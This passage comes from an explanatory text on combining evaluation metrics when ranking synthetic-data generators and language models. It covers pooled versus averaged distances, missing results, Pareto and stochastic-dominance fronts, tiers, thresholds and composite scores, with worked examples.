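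Suppose a blood value has a mean of 0 in one hospital and 6 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Generator X reproduces the pooled data, with half its values around 0 and half around 6, so its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 3.16. Generator Y produces only values around 3, with a standard deviation of 1. Values near 3 are rare in both hospitals. The table also includes a simple squared kernel distance whose two features are the value and its square.

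| Generator | Fréchet, averaged | Fréchet, pooled | Kernel, averaged | Kernel, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (realistic) | 13.7 | 0 | 333 | 0 |
| Y (unrealistic) | 9.0 | 4.7 | 414 | 81 |

The averaged Fréchet distance ranks Y first, even though X is perfect and almost no real patients resemble Y's typical patient. The kernel distance ranks X first with or without averaging, because averaging adds exactly 333 to both generators' distances.

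The order of aggregation caused the error, and a reference entry would again have revealed it. If the hospitals had scored the pooled real records as if a generator had produced them, the records would have scored 13.7, worse than Y. A metric that ranks real data below a generator's output needs an explanation before anyone uses it to pick a winner.

The hospitals can fix this without exchanging records. Each can send its number of rows, means and covariances, which are enough to calculate the pooled mean and covariance exactly. If the generator can produce separate data for each hospital, each should compare its own records with the data made for it. Averaging those distances is then sensible.

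### When the hard datasets are missing

A model can get a higher average with a missing result than with a good one. In this invented example, three models are scored from 0 to 100 on three fairly easy datasets and two hard ones, but Model F has no results on the hard ones.

| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
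| F | 84 | 80 | 70 | – | – | 78.0 |
| G | 86 | 83 | 72 | 50 | 44 | 67.0 |
| H | 80 | 82 | 65 | 54 | 49 | 66.0 |

F's average is 11 points higher than G's, although G beat F on every dataset that both completed. Reporting the number of datasets in each average would have given readers reason to doubt the ranking.

| Remedy | F | G | H | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the datasets that all models completed | 78.0 | 80.3 | 75.7 | G, F, H |
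| Fill each gap with the worst score on that dataset | 65.6 | 67.0 | 66.0 | G, H, F |
| Fill each gap with 0 | 46.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 | G, H, F |
| Estimate the missing scores with a statistical model | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.0 | G, F, H |
| Average over the possible ranks (lower is better) | 2.20 | 1.67 | 2.13 | G, H, F |

Using only the datasets that every model completed requires no guesses, but it discards the hard datasets, and with them the evidence that H is better than G on both. With many models and scattered gaps, there may be no such dataset.

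The statistical model in the fourth row assumes that each score is the sum of a model's general strength and a dataset's easiness. On the first three datasets, F is exactly as good as the average of G and H, so the statistical model fills in F's missing scores with their average on the other two, 52 and 46.5. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a more elaborate version of this idea. The assumption fails if F is particularly weak on hard datasets, which may be why its results are missing.

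The rank-based method assumes less about the size of the scores. H beats G on each hard dataset, but F could be first, second or third. Averaging over these possibilities gives expected ranks of 1.33 for H, 2 for F and 2.67 for G. The method treats F's three possible positions as equally likely, even though F ranked behind G on every other dataset.

All five remedies put G first, but they differ on the order of F and H. No method can settle that order from these results, because it depends on scores that nobody has measured. It is more informative to calculate what F would need to score, so that readers can judge how plausible that is. F would have to average more than 48 on the two hard datasets to overtake H, and more than 50.5 to overtake G. On those datasets, G averaged 47 and H averaged 51.5.

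The right remedy also depends on why a result is missing. If the evaluator ran out of money, a statistical estimate is reasonable. If developers chose which results to publish, the missing ones are probably worse than an estimate. If the model couldn't run on the dataset, someone with similar data should count the missing result as a failure.

The last situation applies to GReaT, which couldn't process the News dataset in Ketata and colleagues' comparison. Based on the averages given earlier, GReaT would stay ahead of TabDDPM over all seven datasets with any News score above about 28, roughly 10 points below TabDDPM's 38.59. If GReaT were given a score of 0 for failing to run, it would average 68.5 and fall behind TabDDPM's 72.5. Users with short tables can reasonably prefer GReaT, but it can't handle tables like News.

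Whole models can be missing too, which affects any result stated as a rank. In the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, two thirds of the teams that had scored at least 0.2 in the validation phase entered the final test, but only 30% of those with negative scores did. Wang and colleagues' entry fell from the top 8.4% of the validation leaderboard to the top 12.6% of the test leaderboard. Among the 617 teams on both leaderboards, it fell less, from the top 13.5% to the top 15.9%.

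## Reporting results without forcing a single order

An evaluator can report which models nobody has a reason to choose, which ones the data can't separate, and which ones fail a requirement, without putting all the models in one order. These summaries leave more decisions to the reader, and each has its own drawbacks.

### The Pareto front

The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. Among generators A, B, C and D, it contains all but D, which both B and C beat on every metric. Finding the front doesn't require scaling or weighting the metrics. Any composite score that improves whenever one of its metrics improves will rank a member of the front first.

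Adding a weak model disturbs a Pareto front less than it disturbs a ranking by mean rank. On HELM's questions about world history, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models by their average position on accuracy, time and answer length, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Llama-2 couldn't have removed any of the 15 from the Pareto front, because a model can't dominate another that is more accurate.

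The main drawback of reporting the Pareto front is that with many metrics, almost every model is on it. If ten models' rankings were unrelated from one metric to another, the front would contain an average of 2.9 models with two metrics, 5.1 with three, 8.1 with five and 9.4 with seven. Real metrics usually agree to some extent, so real fronts tend to be smaller.

A model can also be on the front without being good. A copy of the training data is on it because its distance is 0, which no model can beat. A generator of random noise is also on the front, because attacks on it succeed only 50% of the time, compared with 52% for C.

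### Dominance when the results are noisy

If two models are equally good on three metrics and the errors are independent, one will appear to dominate the other 25% of the time. Conversely, a model that is slightly worse on every metric needs only one lucky result to stay on the Pareto front.

To claim that model X dominates model Y, an evaluator has to show that X is better on every metric. If each metric's test has a 5% error rate and all of them have to succeed, the combined claim has an error rate of at most 5%. To claim that Y belongs on the Pareto front, the evaluator has to show that, for each rival, Y is better on at least one metric. The evaluator should correct for the number of metrics, because Y could look better on one of them by chance.

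*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) presents a procedure that finds the front from human votes with a chosen error rate. The procedure removes a model only if another is better on every metric, so a tie on one metric is enough to keep it. Shan, Ai and Ren argue that a user who cares only about the tied metric has no reason to reject either model, and might choose by cost or availability. The rule is also practical because no finite number of votes can prove an exact tie.

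The procedure estimates each model's win rate on each metric against opponents drawn at random from the whole pool. After every batch of votes, it classifies the models whose status is clear and uses further votes to assess the rest. Classified models remain available as opponents, so win rates are always measured against the whole pool. Shan and colleagues found three models on the front using Chatbot Arena votes on coding, mathematics and following instructions.

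With ten models, three metrics and a 5% error rate, such a guarantee requires about 22,500 votes per model and metric under the default settings before a gap of 7 percentage points in win rates is enough to distinguish two models.

### Tiers

Tiers group models whose scores don't differ significantly, as in *TSGBench*. But two models can differ significantly from each other even when neither differs significantly from a third. Suppose three models score 0.70, 0.73 and 0.76, and only differences above 0.05 are significant. The top and bottom models differ significantly, but the middle model doesn't differ significantly from either. Tiers that don't overlap must therefore either put the top and bottom models together or separate the middle model from at least one of the others. Overlapping groups, one with the top two models and one with the bottom two, are less tidy but show all three comparisons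 accurately.

A shared tier isn't evidence that models are equally good, because with few enough runs every model ends up in the top tier, even the weak ones. Evaluators who publish tiers should also state how large a difference their data could have detected.

### Thresholds

A threshold suits a strict requirement, such as a hospital's rule that attack success must not exceed 0.65. However, a generator at 0.649 passes and one at 0.651 fails, even though nobody could tell them apart in use. When results are noisy, a generator whose true value is exactly at the limit passes about half the time.

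The hospital could be stricter and require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 0.65. If generator B's attack success of 0.60 came from five runs with a standard error of 0.03, its interval would be 0.52 to 0.68, and B would fail. With 20 runs and the same spread, the interval would be 0.57 to 0.63, and B would pass. A generator can therefore fail because it leaks too much or only because it was tested in too few runs. That is reasonable for a safety requirement, where the developer should have to supply the evidence, but much less reasonable for ranking models by quality.

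### Screens followed by simulated dominance

*Beyond Realism* (Simionescu and Costa, 2026) combines thresholds with dominance in a method called GUIDE, which gives each generator four scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Quality | Performance of a classifier trained on generated data, divided by that of one trained on real data |
| Utility | Improvement from adding generated data to the real training data, divided by the improvement from adding as much new real data |
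| Indistinguishability | How hard it is for a classifier to tell real samples from generated ones |
| Similarity | How evenly real and generated samples of the same class mix among their nearest neighbours |

Their Quality is close to what the other sections call utility, while their Utility measures how much the generated data add to real data. For example, if a classifier scores 0.80 when trained on the original real data, 0.84 with extra real data added and 0.82 with generated data added instead, Utility is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. If extra real data hardly help, this ratio is meaningless and the generator gets no rank.

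GUIDE subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each score and checks whether the result still reaches a threshold. It then groups the generators by how many of these four screens they fail, with the fewest failures first. To order the generators within a group, it runs a simulation:

1. Evaluate each generator on many resamples of the data, and convert the quartiles of each score into an approximate mean and standard deviation.
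2. Draw a random value for every score from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and clip it to between 0 and 1.
3. Record which generators dominate which others in this draw.
4. Repeat many times, then rank the generators by how often they dominated another.

Simionescu and Costa tested 13 molecule generators, and only STGG and two versions of S4DD, a language model for chemistry, passed all four screens. A third version of S4DD had good average ranks but failed at least one screen. All 13 passed the Indistinguishability screen, so it had no effect on the groups.

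Whether a generator passes a screen can depend heavily on how the evaluator measures it. In controlled experiments with artificial data, the share of runs that failed the Utility screen was 0% with a nearest-neighbour classifier, 48% with logistic regression and 50% with naive Bayes. Counting failures also ignores their severity, so a generator that narrowly fails two screens ranks below one that fails a single screen completely.

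The simulation can also rank a model first solely because its privacy measurement is noisy. Suppose A, B and C are in the same group, B's attack score averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the other scores barely vary. B is already better than C on distance and utility, so it dominates C whenever its attack score reaches C's 0.96, which happens in about 11% of draws. No other pair produces any dominance, so B ranks first. Halving the noise would reduce the 11% to less than 1%, and with exact measurements all three would tie.

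Simionescu and Costa warn that the counts aren't probabilities that one generator is better, that the margins in their experiments are approximate, and that the resamples don't include variation from retraining. The list of failed screens, published with the four scores, is more useful than the final order.

### Dominance over a whole collection of datasets

When models are compared on several datasets, a model can stay on the Pareto front by doing well on just one. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven classifiers on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. All seven were on the Pareto front, because no classifier dominated another on every dataset.

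Their alternative, generalised stochastic dominance (GSD), compares models using all of their results. They illustrate it with invented accuracies and speeds, shown here for two classifiers, X and Y.

| Classifier | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Y | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

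Y is better on the first two datasets and X on the last two, so both are on the Pareto front. But if we ignore which dataset each result came from, Y's best slow result (0.99) beats X's (0.96), and their other results are identical. Y therefore dominates X for someone who expects to work on a random dataset of this kind, but X is still the better choice for someone whose data resemble dataset 4.

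In general, let $\Phi_X$ and $\Phi_Y$ be the results of X and Y on a randomly chosen dataset. Y dominates X if

$$\mathrm{E}[u(\Phi_Y)] \ge \mathrm{E}[u(\Phi_X)] \quad \text{for every admissible } u,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one $u$. Here $u$ is a way of valuing results, and it is admissible if it respects the order on every metric and the size of differences on metrics where size is meaningful. Accuracy is such a metric, while Jansen and colleagues sort the times into categories and use only their order. All weighted sums with positive weights are admissible, so a model that dominates another in this sense beats it under any such weights.

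The GSD-front consists of the models that no other model dominates in this way, and it is never larger than the Pareto front. On the 80 datasets, it contained three of the seven classifiers: random forests, nearest neighbours and CART (a single decision tree). CART dominated the other four, including xGBoost, which is usually much stronger. Jansen and colleagues checked that the data support this finding. However, users of the OpenML platform had uploaded the results with varying settings, so the finding may not hold for well-tuned versions of the classifiers.

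They also provide a test of whether a model belongs on the front for the wider population of datasets. A model passes only if the evaluator can reject, for each rival, the hypothesis that the rival dominates it. For support vector machines, the test rejected dominance by four of the six rivals, but not by CART or logistic regression. The four rejections would have held even if up to 7 of the 80 datasets had come from an unrelated source. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) develops a similar test and applies it to language models.

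Being on the front means only that no alternative dominates. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) compared human continuations of 50 prompts with those of a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, under five methods of choosing the next word. The metrics were an automatic score and ratings from two of the paper's authors, who didn't know the source of each text. The human texts had the highest average on all three metrics. But the test established only that none of the five methods dominates human writing, which is much weaker than showing that human writing is better. Even this result might not hold if two of the 50 prompts came from a different source. The automatic score is a weighted combination of three measures, so the analysis didn't avoid weights altogether.

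Jansen and colleagues recommend their method mainly for checking whether a new model could improve on existing ones. The method often leaves several models on the front, so it is less suitable for choosing a single best model.

### Matching the summary to its purpose

Someone choosing a model for a known use should first rule out models that fail any strict requirement, then weight the metrics by their importance for that use to compare the rest.

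Tracking progress over several years requires a stable scale. Fixed anchors and weights provide one, as does a fitted model like Epoch AI's. Mean ranks and min-max scores are unsuitable because they depend on which models are being compared.

A developer looking for weaknesses needs the results for every metric and dataset, sorted from worst to best. Any average would make the weaknesses harder to find. Generator A's developer, for instance, should start with the attack success of 0.90.

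A prize competition needs a rule for picking the winner, and entrants need to know it in advance. Before publishing the rule, the organisers should score some absurd entries, such as a copy of the training data or predictions multiplied by 100, and add limits until these entries lose. They should also decide beforehand what to do if the data can't separate the top two, for example run more tests or split the money.

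### Why not just publish one number?

People who act on an evaluation must eventually choose one model. If they get only a table, many will average its columns themselves, perhaps without rescaling them, or look only at the column that favours the model they already like. An evaluator who knows the metrics can usually build a better composite.

Ranking on a single score also helps protect the test data of a leaderboard that accepts submissions continuously. If the leaderboard announces only new records on that score, developers learn little about the hidden questions. Many more submissions can reach a Pareto front, and announcing each one reveals something about those questions. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that in the worst case the test data needed to keep the best scores accurate grows exponentially with the number of metrics,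 up to a limit set by the number of submissions.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models answers each question, then used the feedback to combine these rules into a final entry. When the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every entry on the front, in 95% of trials the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. This happened in 49% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records on a single score. The attack took up to 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. A comparison published once, with no further submissions, isn't exposed to it.

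These are good reasons to publish a composite, but not to publish it alone. Each user has to choose one model, but users with different needs should choose different models, and a composite that uses somebody else's weights can lead all of them to the wrong one. Publishing the table as well lets them apply their own weights. Leaderboards that accept submissions continuously can limit how often each developer enters and release the detailed results only at intervals.

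### A model report for A, B and C

Suppose an evaluator fixed equal weights and the earlier anchors (10 and 0 for distance, 0.50 and 0.92 for utility, 1.0 and 0.5 for attack success) before seeing any results. They then trained each generator five times on the same real table, using a different seed each time, and measured all three metrics after every run.

| Generator | Distance, runs 1–5 | Utility, runs 1–5 | Attack success, runs 1–5 |
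|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.90, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.89, 0.86 |
| B | 3.4, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2, 4.6 | 0.87, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.85 | 0.69, 0.63, 0.60, 0.57, 0.51 |
| C | 4.6, 5.3, 5.0, 4.8, 5.3 | 0.82, 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.50, 0.54, 0.52, 0.51, 0.53 |

The next table gives the averages with 95% confidence intervals that reflect variation from retraining on this data table. The composite's interval comes from the composite scores of the five runs.

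| Generator | Distance (lower is better) | Utility (higher is better) | Attack success (lower is better) | Composite (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 ± 0.39 | 0.900 ± 0.009 | 0.900 ± 0.034 | 0.651 ± 0.011 |
| B | 4.00 ± 0.56 | 0.860 ± 0.020 | 0.600 ± 0.083 | 0.752 ± 0.028 |
| C | 5.00 ± 0.38 | 0.800 ± 0.020 | 0.520 ± 0.020 | 0.725 ± 0.041 |

The 95% intervals for the differences in composite score are 0.074 to 0.129 for B minus A, 0.033 to 0.115 for C minus A, and −0.015 to 0.070 for B minus C. B and C therefore share the top tier, and A is below them. The first two differences remain significant after correction for three comparisons.

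All three generators are on the observed Pareto front, but C's place is less certain. It depends on C leaking less than B, and the interval for that advantage, −0.002 to 0.162, just includes zero, so the five runs don't quite rule out that B dominates C.

B still ranks first for privacy weights between about 0.20 and 0.43, but the runs are enough to distinguish it from both rivals only between about 0.22 and 0.28. The equal weights chosen in advance fall outside this narrower range.

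The evaluator can claim that B and C score higher overall than A on this table, with these anchors and equal weights, but that five training runs don't establish which of B and C is better.
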